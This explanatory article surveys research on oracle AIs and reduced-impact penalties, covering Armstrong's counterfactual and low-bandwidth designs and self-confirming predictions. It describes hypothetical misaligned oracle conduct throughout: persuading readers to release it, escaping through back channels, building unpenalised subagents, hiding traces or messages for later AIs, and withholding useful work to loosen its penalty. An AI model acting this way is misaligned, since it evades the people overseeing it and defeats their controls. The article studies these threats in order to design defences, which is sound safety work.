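# Reduced-impact oracles: limiting an AI's influence to its answers

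## What is an oracle AI, and how can it influence the world?

An oracle AI is an AI that is only allowed to answer questions. People read its answers and decide for themselves what to do. The idea comes from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Researchers developed it with superintelligent systems in mind, meaning ones that outperform humans at nearly all intellectual work. A system much smarter than its readers can steer events through its answers alone, and most of the literature on oracles is about this problem.

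The case for building an oracle is that it would be safer than an AI that can act freely. Suppose designers give a superintelligent system a slightly wrong goal. If the system can act freely, it will pursue that goal with great power to shape the future. An oracle with the same goal has to go through a person first, who can refuse to act on its answers.

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the University of Oxford examined this case in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Minds and Machines*. They looked at this narrower design because the general problem of flawed goals had turned out to be harder to solve than people expected. They criticised various methods of controlling it and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous.

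A year later, Armstrong (2013) put the comparison more firmly in *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI*. He wrote that oracles are "not particularly safe", because humans can still fall into traps, give in to social engineering (manipulation that gets someone to break a security rule) or become dependent on the answers. But he considered them "strictly safer than general AIs", with room for many further precautions. "Strictly" makes sense when comparing the same system with and without the restriction, since a free AI can do everything an oracle can and more. It is less reliable as a prediction about people, who might build a superintelligence sooner, or trust it further, because the restriction reassures them.

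*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites the 2012 paper for the view that isolating a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with its users', offers little guarantee of safety. This sounds harsher than the 2012 paper's own verdict but is compatible with it, because an oracle can be safer than the alternative without being safe.

### Around the answers and through them

Any oracle needs an answer channel, the one route by which its output is allowed to affect the world, such as a screen or a particular wire. Every other route is a back channel. An oracle would be using a back channel if it found a flaw in its host computer and copied itself onto the internet, or if it left a small device running in the room after its operators had switched the oracle off.

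Armstrong separated the two routes in a 2013 post, *Reduced impact AI*. It proposes penalizing any detectable trace that the AI leaves in the future, but deliberately exempts whatever passes through the answer channel. An AI could therefore satisfy the penalty perfectly and still send a message that ruins its reader. Armstrong warned that the channel's content remains potentially very dangerous and that people need other precautions against it.

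In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) assume that the "boxing" (the confinement that closes off the back channels) is perfect. The remaining problem is that "the AI can affect the world through its answers". People consult an oracle in order to act differently afterwards, so removing this influence would make the oracle useless. Designers can hope to remove the oracle's motive for choosing answers by their effect on the reader.

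### An oracle that talks its way out

An oracle's motive here means little more than a tendency to earn reward. A reward is a number that designers attach to what a system does, and training adjusts the system to earn more of it. For an oracle, the natural reward is a score for accuracy. An episode is one question, its answer and the reward for that answer. Armstrong's oracles are episodic, meaning that the reward arrives before the episode ends and nothing that happens later counts toward it. This assumption excludes strategies that span several episodes, such as answering honestly to build trust for a later deception.

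The 2017 paper then models manipulation in a few steps.

1. The oracle cannot leave its box unaided. It receives a question and picks one output from the list of all the outputs it could produce.
2. It picks the output with the highest expected reward.
3. For an ordinary answer, the reward depends on how good the answer is.
4. At least one output on the list would lead whoever reads it to let the oracle out, and an oracle that gets out receives the highest possible reward.
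5. So the oracle picks that output, whatever the question was.

Let $R(o)$ be the expected reward of output $o$, and let $o^*$ be the output that leads to release. Then $R(o^*) = R_{\max}$ by step 4. An honest answer can match this only if it is certain to earn a perfect score. Questions worth asking a superintelligence are rarely that easy, so the honest answer normally has a lower expected reward than $o^*$. The oracle in this argument favours release only because of the reward, not out of ill will towards anybody.

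An oracle can be "released" without a dramatic jailbreak. Armstrong gives the example of an oracle whose economic advice is so good that humanity comes to depend on it. The oracle can then demand more influence in exchange for further advice, even if all of its advice is true.

Persuasion is hard to model, so the July 2017 text of the paper also recasts the problem as one of cryptography. Alice questions the oracle, and an eavesdropper, Eve, sees everything that Alice receives. A secret key replaces the argument that would convince Alice, and the oracle gets its maximal reward if Eve learns the key. One can think of Eve as Alice after the argument has changed her mind. Alice may run automated tests on a response before deciding whether to receive it, but she doesn't know how long the key is. Nobody knows how to measure Alice's gullibility, but longer arguments are more likely to convince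 her, so the cryptographic version uses a quantity that can be measured, the amount of information that reaches Eve.

The argument depends mostly on step 4, which the authors assume without trying to prove. They list what they would need to know to do better: how powerful AIs could become and when, whether such systems should be seen as agents with their own goals, how easily answers can manipulate people, and what precautions people would take. Since they could settle none of this, they assumed the worst case, an arbitrarily superintelligent oracle with a goal of escaping and an argument that works. They call this the "omnipotence test", which a design passes if it remains safe as the AI's capability increases. The test is attractive because a design that removes the motive to manipulate doesn't depend on guessing how persuasive the oracle will be.

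There is some evidence for this assumption, though it's thin. Armstrong mentions informal experiments in which one person played the oracle and often succeeded in talking another into letting it out of its box. These were games between humans with little at stake, so they are weak evidence of how a trained team would handle a real system. He also describes news aggregators that feed users stories reinforcing what they already think as very weak manipulative oracles. This example seems more telling, because the manipulation involved no superintelligence and no box, and resulted from a program choosing its output by how readers reacted.

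A worst-case model gives no probabilities, so a laboratory cannot use it to estimate how likely a particular oracle is to manipulate a particular reader, or to judge whether a second reader with a veto would help. The model also assumes that the oracle pursues its reward, though training may not produce such an oracle. And because all the harm in the model comes from the oracle's release, it leaves out the harm an oracle can do while it stays in its box and answers accurately.

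### Forecasts that cause what they predict

A self-confirming prediction comes true because people see it and react to it. In the textbook case, an authority announces that a bank is about to fail, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails, though it might otherwise have carried on for years.

Suppose the bank has a 5% chance of failing this year if nobody publishes a forecast. Depositors ignore any published estimate up to 20%, but a higher one makes them run, and the bank then fails with probability 99%. An oracle rewarded for accuracy could announce either 5%, which is right because nobody reacts, or 99%, which is right because depositors run. An announcement of 30% would be wrong, because it would set off the run and raise the chance of failure to 99%.

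So there are two correct forecasts, and the oracle has to give one of them. Suppose its penalty is the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, with failure counted as 1 and survival as 0. When a forecast $p$ matches the true probability, the average penalty is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and 0.0099 for the 99% forecast, about a fifth as large. An oracle that takes the effect of its own answer into account will therefore announce 99%, and the bank, which would very probably have survived otherwise, will fail.

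Accuracy is the only goal in the oracle's calculation, which involves no wish to escape. The oracle favors the bank run because a bank in the middle of a run is easier to predict than a healthy one. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* raises the general concern that evaluating oracles on predictive accuracy gives them an incentive to use their answers to make the world more predictable.

An oracle can also end up making self-fulfilling predictions without modelling its own influence. Suppose it initially overestimates the risk to a few such banks, giving each a 30% chance of failing. These predictions trigger runs, and nearly all of the banks fail. An oracle that learns from these outcomes will conclude that banks of this kind fail 99% of the time, and from then on its predictions will be right.

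Economists knew the underlying structure long before anyone worried about AI. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) traces it to work from 1954 by Grunberg and Modigliani and by Simon on the correct public prediction, and writes the condition in one line:

$$P(B \mid A, \text{answer} = p) = p$$

Here $B$ is the event in question, $A$ is the background information, and $p$ is the probability that the oracle reports. The left-hand side is the chance of $B$ once people have read the answer $p$, and the prediction is self-consistent when that chance equals $p$. Usually several values of $p$ satisfy the equation, as 5% and 99% both do for the bank, and the paper comments that choosing among them "is an act". This is a problem for the idea of an oracle, because a system meant only to describe the world is in these cases choosing between two futures, and the goal of accuracy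 gives it no reason to choose the one its users would prefer.

Paul Christiano, another researcher in the field, asked Armstrong whether a simple sequence predictor, which takes in a series of observations and predicts the next one, could replace a system with an explicit reward. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, replied that it could, but that the problem would remain. If the prediction goes out into the world, only a self-confirming prediction turns out correct, so a plain predictor already searches for one. He added that unless people understand the structure of the world very well, they have no idea where that prediction might lie. We can identify the two candidates in the bank example because it specifies how depositors react, but nobody has a list of candidates for a real economy.

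Self-confirming predictions are in one respect harder to guard against than escape. People can see that something has gone wrong when an oracle persuades someone to release it, but an audit of the oracle that ruined the bank would find an excellent track record and give them reason to trust it more. Rewarding accuracy also discourages warnings that help people avert a disaster. If the oracle announces a 60% risk of failure and the regulator then saves the bank, the forecast looks bad.

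*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) still discusses this problem as an objection to its own design. When several predictions are self-consistent, the design leaves the choice between them to a surrounding layer of software rather than the predictor. Somebody has to write the criteria this software uses, but they are explicit and audited, so people can see how the choice is made.

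### How Armstrong's proposals developed

Most of the work after 2012 appeared as posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two sites where safety researchers publish and criticise drafts. The trace penalty came first, in 2013, and dealt with back channels. By 2015 Armstrong had turned to the content of answers: *An Oracle standard trick* recommends that designers, by default, make an oracle act as if nobody will read its message.

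In July 2016, Armstrong posted a draft abstract with three designs under provisional names. *Three Oracle designs* (Armstrong, 2016) reported that two of them, the Counterfactually Unread Agent and the Verified Selective Agent, could tolerate a slightly imperfect implementation, while the third, the Virtual-world Time-bounded Agent, could not. That is probably why the third design was gone by July 2017, when the paper kept the same title but presented only two designs. The counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when its answer stays hidden from people, and the low-bandwidth oracle must choose from a short list of answers.

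The post on sequence predictors followed in May 2019. Later that year, Armstrong offered $1,000 in *Contest* for good questions to ask either design, with entries due by 31 August. By then he considered the two designs among the safest available, but it was unclear how useful they could be, because their users cannot ask whatever they like.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" as a safer alternative to AI agents. Citing the 2017 paper, it suggests asking for the probability of an event on the assumption that the AI's output has no influence on reality.

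## Can an AI be kept from influencing the world except through its answers?

In the 2013 post *Reduced impact AI*, Armstrong tried to prevent an AI from influencing the world except through its answers, without confining it. In his example, a comet is on course for Earth. Governments have built a laser on the Moon that could vaporise the comet, but they don't have enough data to aim the laser, so they ask a superintelligent AI for the coordinates. The AI can move around freely, and its naively specified goal is to save all humans, which such a powerful system might pursue by taking over the planet. Armstrong wanted a formula that would make the AI supply the coordinates and then switch itself off without doing anything else.

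The formula rewards reduced impact, which means leaving the future almost as it would have been if nobody had switched the AI on. *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong's first attempt in 2012, has an AI write the source code for a second AI, and a random event has a small chance of erasing that code before it runs. The first AI predicts the world with and without the second and is penalized for differences across an enormous list of measurements, including every country's GDP, the volume of sewage in every city and ticket prices for travelling circuses. Armstrong admitted that the second AI could in theory take over the cosmos while barely changing these measurements. In 2013 he dropped the list and asked instead whether anyone examining the future could tell that the AI had ever run.

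### Building the penalty

The formula needs a precise meaning for "the AI never ran". Armstrong makes the AI's start depend on a physical event $X$, such as an electron reaching the end of a slightly noisy wire. The electron nearly always arrives and turns the AI on, but very rarely it fails to arrive ($\neg X$) and the AI stays off.

Next comes $S$, a record of the whole world about 50 years later, down to the position and velocity of every particle, with some noise added. The noise is essential, because in a deterministic universe perfect data about the future would give away the entire past. If $B$ is the background knowledge from before the start, the evidence about the AI in $S$ is the ratio

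$$\frac{P(S\mid X,B)}{P(S\mid \neg X,B)}$$

A large ratio means that the future contains many signs that the AI ran. A ratio of 1 means that the data provide no evidence either way. To make a ratio of 1 achievable, Armstrong has the AI work in a private room for an hour, after which its memory is overwritten and someone shakes the room vigorously. The room keeps the public from noticing that the AI was started, but it does not contain the AI.

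The AI can't see $S$, which lies in the future, so it has to estimate what an idealised version of itself, with almost unlimited time and memory, would conclude from $S$. Hiding the evidence from human investigators is therefore not enough.

Suppose $S$ records just one thing, whether a certain trace is there. The trace appears with probability 0.5 if the AI ran and 0.1 if it did not. In worlds where the AI ran, the ratio is 5 half the time (trace present) and about 0.56 the other half (trace absent), so its expected value is

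$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.1}+\frac{0.5^2}{0.9}\approx 2.78$$

If the AI is more careful and the trace appears with probability 0.11, the expected ratio falls to about 1.001. For a trace with probability $p$ when the AI ran and $q$ when it did not, the general result is

$$\frac{p^2}{q}+\frac{(1-p)^2}{1-q}=1+\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}$$

This equals 1 only when $p=q$. For any number of possible traces, the expected ratio likewise reaches its minimum of 1 only when the two distributions match. The average has to be over worlds where the AI ran, because an average over worlds where it stayed off would equal 1 whatever the AI did, making the penalty useless.

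An AI that only minimised this ratio would do nothing at all. Armstrong therefore adds a task utility $U$, which lies between 0 and 1, and a weight $\lambda$ for the penalty. The AI picks the action $a$ that maximises

$$E'(U\mid a)-\lambda\,E'\!\left(\frac{P(S\mid X,B)}{P(S\mid\neg X,B)}\,\Big|\,a\right)$$

where $E'$ is the AI's own best estimate. In the toy example, let the task be worth the full utility of 1, and let doing nothing be worth 0 with a ratio of 1. The AI will do the task conspicuously (ratio 2.78) only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.56, but it will do it discreetly (ratio 1.001) for any $\lambda$ up to about 900. A weight anywhere between those figures would give the designers what they want.

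The comet example has no such comfortable range, because the AI cannot save the Earth without leaving a trace. Life on Earth fifty years later would itself be evidence that the AI had acted. If the penalty for impact were heavy enough, the AI would let the comet hit.

### Exempting the answer

This is why Armstrong exempts the answer channel. In both halves of the ratio, he treats the output $O$ as something the examiner of the future already knows. Someone who knows that the right coordinates arrived will expect to find the Earth intact, so finding it intact gives them no further evidence about whether the AI ran. Signs of any other activity still count against the AI.

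The lower half of the ratio now describes a situation in which the AI stayed off but its message came out anyway. To make this possible, Armstrong connects the output wire to a noisy gas whenever the AI fails to start, so that random fluctuations in the gas produce a message. They will almost never produce useful coordinates, but this doesn't matter because the formula depends only on what the future would look like if they did.

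Daniel Dewey, another researcher, spotted a flaw. Suppose you learn that the start signal failed and that perfect coordinates came down the wire anyway. You wouldn't conclude that the gas had typed them. You would suspect that the AI had come on in some other way, perhaps because of a passing cosmic ray. The "no AI" world would then contain an AI, possibly one busy taking over, and a real takeover might not look very different from this baseline. So in the lower half Armstrong replaced $O$ with $\tilde O$, which means the same message, typed by the gas and by nothing else:

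$$\max_a\ E'(U\mid a)-\lambda\,E'\!\left(\frac{P(S\mid X,O,B)}{P(S\mid\neg X,\tilde O,B)}\,\Big|\,a\right)$$

One commenter doubted that this fully solves the problem. Random noise would produce a given 100-byte message about once in $10^{241}$ tries, so almost any other explanation is more likely, including aliens manipulating the gas as a prank. An AI that accepted such an explanation would minimise its impact on a world that isn't ours. The commenter suggested splitting long questions into many one-bit questions, which would make the coincidence much less unlikely.

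### Objections to the 2013 design

The commenter asked whether the AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the fiftieth putting everything back. Armstrong replied that it would have to hide those years from an intelligence greater than itself, which would mean creating people with false memories of a history that never happened and catching up with light that had already left the Earth carrying the true record. He proposed making the data in $S$ more precise further from Earth, so that escaping light would be even harder to fake. The commenter then suggested that the AI could let the comet break up into a dust cloud that hides the Earth from the rest of the universe. Armstrong's replies don't refute this version, though he liked the idea of examining a whole interval, such as years 50 to 60. Examining the world much sooner would also help, but he had chosen 50 years so that all evidence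 of what happened in the room could fade.

Another commenter suggested that the AI could hide a message too subtle for the idealised examiner to detect and leave it for a much later AI to find. Armstrong agreed that such cooperation is a problem, but said it requires a dangerous later AI, which would be very bad news anyway. This is only a partial defence, because the examiner works from noisy data while a later AI could inspect the hidden object itself, and because the message might be what makes the later AI dangerous.

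If designers start with a high $\lambda$ and lower it until the AI does something useful, the AI might withhold useful work so that its successor gets a looser penalty. Armstrong thought he could block such implicit bargains between AIs with a separate technique. He worried less about the amount of noise in $S$. He argued that an hour's work in a closed room is hard to detect after 50 years even with little noise, while an AI spreading across the universe would be detectable even with a lot.

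The method also depends on the AI correctly identifying physical things such as the event $X$, the gas and itself. Armstrong agreed that the method fails if the AI misidentifies them. He still thought this was easier than the main alternative, giving an AI a full account of human values, because his approach "requires that we solve physics and position" and leaves the moral problems aside.

Armstrong conceded that the method doesn't make the answer itself safe. It only ensures, in his words, that "the output channel is the only unsafe part of the system". When a commenter asked how this improved on locking the AI in a box, Armstrong said that for the moment there was little difference. Another commenter gave a better answer, which was that a smarter AI is harder to box but better at satisfying a penalty.

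### The general version

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) developed these ideas into a general framework, which Armstrong shared publicly in 2017. The AI maximises $u-\mu R$, where $u$ is a bounded task goal, $R$ measures impact and $\mu$ sets the weight on $R$, as $\lambda$ did earlier. The baseline is still the world in which the AI was never turned on.

They offer several candidates for $R$. One revives the list of measurements from 2012, now with millions or billions of entries such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange:

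$$R=\max_w\,|P(V_w\mid X)-P(V_w\mid\neg X)|$$

Here $V_w$ is the full set of values in a possible world $w$. An AI that had already seized the world could set these values as it pleased, so the list has to include values that would change earlier, while the AI is still gaining power. The probabilities are forecasts, so unpredictable effects don't count. For example, if the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter whose mood then decides a very close election, it has changed history, but nobody could have predicted that change from knowing the AI was on.

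Another candidate measure is also based on undetectability. The idealised examiner receives a growing random sample of the future, and the measure is how much of it the examiner needs before the odds reach ten to one. This number is small for a destructive AI and large for one whose effects are hard to detect, so designers would have to reverse its sign before using it as a penalty.

Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that designers might lower $\mu$ a million times with no result, then on the next step jump from an AI that does nothing to a dangerous one. There may be no safe setting in between, because news that an AI had done anything at all could affect economic policy and the future of AI development.

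They also look for ways to get useful work without exempting the whole message. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random choice replaces it if the AI is off. If the chosen stock beats all the others, the operators announce that the advice was good. The AI must have a low impact given that announcement, so the world in which it picked the winner has to resemble one in which a random choice did. The AI makes a good outcome more likely, but chance could have produced the same outcome.

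### Two AIs with half an answer each

In April 2015 Armstrong proposed another way to do without a privileged channel, because exempting one felt like cheating to him. In his example, two AIs aim a laser at an asteroid. The first supplies the horizontal coordinate and the second supplies the vertical. Each has a reduced-impact goal that counts only the worlds in which the other's signal is scrambled. In those worlds the laser misses whatever the first AI does, so giving the correct horizontal coordinate changes almost nothing, and the AI gives it. The second AI gives the correct vertical coordinate for the same reason. Neither signal is actually scrambled, so the laser destroys the asteroid.

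The design doesn't rely on fooling the AIs, so it would still work if a superintelligence saw through the trick, as critics said one would. Each AI may know that the other is working, since its goal gives no weight to worlds where that is true. Another objection seems stronger to me. In the worlds that count, the asteroid hits the Earth, so the AI has no reason to avoid harm that would appear only afterwards. One commenter imagined an AI that funds extra hardware through a Ponzi scheme, selling only to investors who won't want their money back before the impact.

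The scheme also breaks down if the AIs are robots that can walk around and see each other running. Each robot would then have to act as if the other were off while seeing that it is on, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect the robots' behaviour to become undefined.

Vanessa Kosoy, another safety researcher, questioned the example in a comment on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017). If people have a formal model of the laser and the asteroid, she wrote, they can ask a safe oracle that only does mathematics. But if the AI has to work out the physics itself, it could use even a "correct" coordinate to influence the world in some unintended way. Someone replied on the LessWrong copy of the post that the example illustrates how two uncoordinated AIs can limit their impact and isn't a proposal for deflecting asteroids. That answers her first point but not her second, which applies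 to any task where people can't check what else an answer might do.

### The subagent problem

The two-coordinate scheme is vulnerable to subagents, which are AIs or other helpers that an AI creates to pursue its goal. Instead of sending its coordinate, an AI could build a robot that sends the coordinate if the other AI's signal is scrambled and does something terrible if it isn't. The first AI's goal ignores the second case, so the robot counts as harmless. Armstrong suggested also testing whether a superintelligence that saw only the first AI's output could work out that the other AI's signal mattered to that AI. If it couldn't, the robot probably behaves the same way whether or not the signal is scrambled. He said the idea still had holes.

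The difficulty extends beyond lasers. In *The subagent problem is really hard*, from September 2015, Armstrong observed that an AI with a limit on its computing time can satisfy the limit by building a second AI that has none. Switching off the original then achieves little. Banning subagents would require defining them, and he couldn't find a definition that worked. A corporation, an employee, or an idea that spreads through the population might count as a subagent, and the AI could build any kind that the definition missed.

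Impact penalties avoid the need to define a subagent by limiting influence, whether it comes from the AI or from something it made. Armstrong thought the undetectability version was the most promising, because a surviving subagent would be a detectable trace. This helps the 2013 design more than its 2015 successor, whose penalty applies only in worlds that don't occur. Armstrong's 2020 *Subagents and impact measures* examined how subagents can get around later penalties too.

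### Can impact penalties work at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, criticized the approach as soon as Armstrong posted the 2012 version. He argued that every action has side effects that spread, so an AI penalized for changing the world might deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel them out. He expected such an AI to "exert lots and lots of power". Another commenter gave an example in which an oracle answers "yes", the reader sneezes, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. To cancel out that effect, the oracle breaks out and destroys Florida the way a hurricane would.

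Paul Christiano replied that the AI can always do nothing. If its task is worth at most 1, it will never accept a penalty greater than 1 to complete it, so the designers only need a measure that gives massive nanotechnology a penalty above 1. He added that the penalty depends on what the AI can predict, and nobody can predict how a sneeze will affect the weather. Yudkowsky answered that one predictable side effect would be enough, such as an answer that foreseeably leads a researcher to break up with a partner.

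The 2013 formula handles this case. The gas types the same message in the baseline world, so the researcher reads it there too, the relationship ends in both worlds, and the AI has nothing to undo. But the formula does this by exempting everything that follows from the answer, including any harm.

*Low impact*, an article on Arbital, a site that explained alignment research, argues that no simple exemption from an impact penalty will work. An AI that cures cancer might kill other people to keep the death rate constant. Exempting the consequences of success would prevent this, but it would also excuse an AI that painted cars pink using self-replicating machines that then kept replicating. Telling acceptable consequences from unacceptable ones seems to require human values, and an impact penalty was attractive because it could do without them. The article also warns against penalties with a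 denominator that can approach zero, as in Armstrong's 2013 ratio. If an AI has a 1% chance of leaving a trace that would otherwise appear in one in a million worlds, the expected ratio is about 101.

Victoria Krakovna, who has developed impact measures, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values. More recently, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) keeps Armstrong's comparison with a world where nobody deploys the AI, but compares the two worlds by how good they are according to human preferences. It defines catastrophe by how much of the benefit of past human activity, or of other favourable conditions, the AI undoes. A cure for cancer then counts as an improvement, whereas Armstrong's penalty would treat it as a large change.

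Most later impact measures are based on options instead of traces. Some penalise an agent for making states of the world unreachable, and others for changing how well it could pursue other goals. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) says these measures are applicable only to fairly simple environments such as grid worlds, since advanced agents work in surroundings they cannot fully observe. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that the measures protect the agent's own options, which may not be the ones people care about.

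There is some evidence from language-model agents that penalties reduce harm but also make the agents less helpful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), a penalty on favours that hurt an absent team cut the rate of harm among favours set up as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. This penalty targeted a harm that the researchers had specified, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well a general measure of change would work.

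The search for a safe weight has made some progress. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that a highly capable agent with an imperfect goal will cause a catastrophe unless its designers specify the goal in astronomical detail. Under the same assumptions, a sufficiently constrained agent can do better than no agent. So a useful middle setting can exist, but the proof doesn't show how to find it. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust the weight of a similar penalty during use, raising it after violations and lowering it after safe actions. This is of little help if the first violation is irreversible.

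Christiano has a more basic doubt about whether a working penalty would address the main danger. He expects people to lose control gradually as they rely on AI to manage a world that changes faster and faster. They would be asking for large effects all along, so limiting impact would not help them much. *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* makes a narrower case that impact measures could be useful for purposes such as testing AIs that might be dangerous and building early systems for limited tasks. An oracle that answers a few well-chosen questions could be one of those systems, provided its answers are safe to read.

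## How can an oracle be rewarded for accuracy without a motive to manipulate its readers?

Armstrong's two designs from 2017 address a danger that his impact penalty left open, that an oracle could manipulate its readers through the content of its answers. The counterfactual oracle has no motive to do this, while the low-bandwidth oracle has a motive but little ability to act on it.

### The counterfactual oracle

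Suppose Alice wants a forecast of a company's profit. In Armstrong's design, an episode goes like this:

1. Alice defines the quantity she wants to know and the source from which a machine can later look up its value.
2. The oracle writes its answer, and a random event with a low probability determines whether an erasure occurs.
3. Usually there is no erasure. The oracle immediately receives a reward of 0 and the episode ends. Alice then reads the answer.
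4. If there is an erasure, the answer stays inside the box and nobody reads it. An automatic system waits for the company's real profit, compares it with the stored answer and pays a reward for accuracy. The episode then ends.

The answer might contain an argument that would persuade Alice to release the oracle. In step 3 she reads it too late for her reaction to affect the reward, and in step 4 she never reads it. A commenter on *Oracle paper*, the post that announced the design, objected that the oracle could repeat the same manipulative answer until Alice saw it. Armstrong replied that an episodic oracle does not optimize for what happens after the current episode.

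*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes the design as a coin flip between two modes. In "read mode" people see the answer but the reward is always 0, and in "reward mode" the reward depends on accuracy but nobody sees the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws both modes as one diagram with two copies of the world. The reward depends only on the copy in which nobody reads the answer, so the oracle gains nothing by changing the copy in which people do. A fair coin would hide half the answers from Alice, which is why Armstrong makes erasures rare.

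### Why the honest answer scores best

The reward for accuracy has to be a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting what it really expects. If $F$ is the unknown quantity and $o$ is the oracle's answer, one such rule is the squared error with a minus sign, $S(F,o)=-(F-o)^2$. Its expected value is

$$E[S(F,o)]=-\mathrm{Var}(F)-(E(F)-o)^2$$

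The first term is uncertainty that no answer can remove. The second is zero when $o=E(F)$, so the expected value of $F$ is the best answer.

This argument assumes that the answer has no effect on $F$. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that if the answer does affect $F$, the argument can fail whichever proper scoring rule the designers choose. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and the chance of a run rises smoothly with the forecast. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once announced. But under squared error, the AI does best by announcing 100%, after which the real chance is 94.6%. Its expected penalty is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the accurate forecast of 90%. The AI therefore makes a run more likely and overstates the risk.

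For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring the highest-scoring answer arbitrarily close to a self-consistent one, provided that the strength of the forecast's effect on the outcome has a known limit. They proved that this is impossible in general for questions with three or more outcomes.

Armstrong leaves the scoring rule alone and changes when it applies. The reward is

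$$R=I_E\cdot S(F,o)$$

where $I_E$ equals 1 if an erasure $E$ occurs and 0 if it doesn't. With the squared error, the expected reward is

$$E[R]=P(E)\cdot E[S(F,o)\mid E]=-P(E)\left[\mathrm{Var}(F\mid E)+(E(F\mid E)-o)^2\right]$$

The oracle's answer can't change $P(E)$, because a random event decides whether the answer is erased. It also can't change the distribution of $F$ when the answer is erased, because nobody reads it. Only the last term depends on $o$, and it vanishes when $o=E(F\mid E)$, the expected value of $F$ if nobody reads the answer. Rarer erasures make the expected reward smaller without changing the best answer, but they slow learning, because only erased episodes provide feedback.

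In the earlier bank example, a counterfactual oracle has no reason to announce 99%. That forecast now has an expected penalty of 0.93, compared with 0.0475 for the honest forecast of 5%.

A counterfactual oracle can also give an answer when no published forecast could be right. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, imagine policymakers who impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half. Distancing always works, and there are always many cases without it, so a high forecast prevents the outbreak and a low one allows it. A counterfactual oracle would report what happens if the policymakers hear nothing. Boeken and colleagues suggest a separate forecast for each policy, which would probably help the policymakers more. But they prove that ordinary scoring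 rules generally fail to reward correct forecasts of this kind, even when the forecast affects the outcome only through the policy.

The choice of scoring rule still matters in the counterfactual design. Suppose Alice asks which value a variable is most likely to take, and how likely that value is. If the oracle is scored by squared error, it could name an impossible value, give it a probability of 0 and get a perfect score. Armstrong suggests a rule such as $2oF-o^2$, where $o$ is the probability the oracle states and $F$ is 1 if the named value occurs and 0 if it doesn't. An honest answer about a value with probability $p$ then has an expected score of $p^2$, so the oracle does best by naming the most likely value.

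### What the design assumes

The automatic scorer must be secure and able to work out $F$ by itself, so Alice must specify her question completely before she asks it. Armstrong allows her to supply part of the score, but she would have to do so dispassionately and without knowing the prediction. The oracle must also be episodic and unable to influence the random event that triggers an erasure. Under the squared error, every inaccurate answer in an erasure earns less than 0, so an oracle that could prevent erasures would have a reason to.

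Alice must also not ask the question again right after an erasure. If she did and read the second answer, the "unread" world would include an oracle's answer, and the oracle would have to account for its effects in the first forecast. One commenter suggested making the oracle assume that all its future answers would go unread too. Armstrong replied that its answers would then depend on what Alice does after a long series of erasures, when she would probably be very frustrated. If one answer in a hundred is erased, three erasures in a row happen once in a million times. He preferred to make erasures rarer and have Alice wait until the outcome is known.

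### Forecasts for a world in which nobody read them

Armstrong illustrated the design with 26 fictional companies, whose average profits run from 23 for company A down to −2 for company Z, with some random variation. A neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units predicts the profit of a randomly chosen company and learns only from erased episodes.

If people read the prediction, the company earns 70% of what it would have earned had nobody read it, plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would earn 6 with the prediction unread, a well-trained counterfactual oracle predicts 6. When people read that prediction, the company earns $0.7\times6+0.6\times6=7.8$. Armstrong writes that once people know the prediction, the oracle can never be right about a profit other than zero. But a prediction of 10.5 would have come true, since $0.7\times6+0.6\times10.5=10.5$, and the counterfactual oracle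 has no reason to look for that number.

As training went on, the error in erased episodes fell, while the error of the published predictions never dropped below a certain minimum. The set-up implies that a fully trained oracle's average squared error is about 1 when nobody reads the prediction and about 15 when people do. The network was far too simple to manipulate anyone, so the experiment does not test safety. It does show that training on erased episodes can teach a network to predict profits as they would be if nobody read the prediction, and that such predictions can be inaccurate once published.

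*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* makes this gap its main objection to counterfactual questions. Someone who has read the answer knows that the premise "nobody reads this" is false, so the answer "describes the wrong world". The paper proposes that an oracle report a range chosen by a fixed rule. Under some assumptions about how people react to ranges, the range runs from the outcome if no forecast were published to the value Alice would reach by repeatedly publishing a forecast and updating it. For the company above, the successive forecasts would be 6, 7.8, 8.88 and so on towards 10.5, so the oracle would report "6 to 10.5".

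This range covers the real world, but somebody has to estimate how people would react to answers that have never been published, which the paper lists as an open question. The counterfactual oracle leaves that estimate to Alice. If she wants to know what will happen after publication, she has to work out the change from 6 to 7.8 herself.

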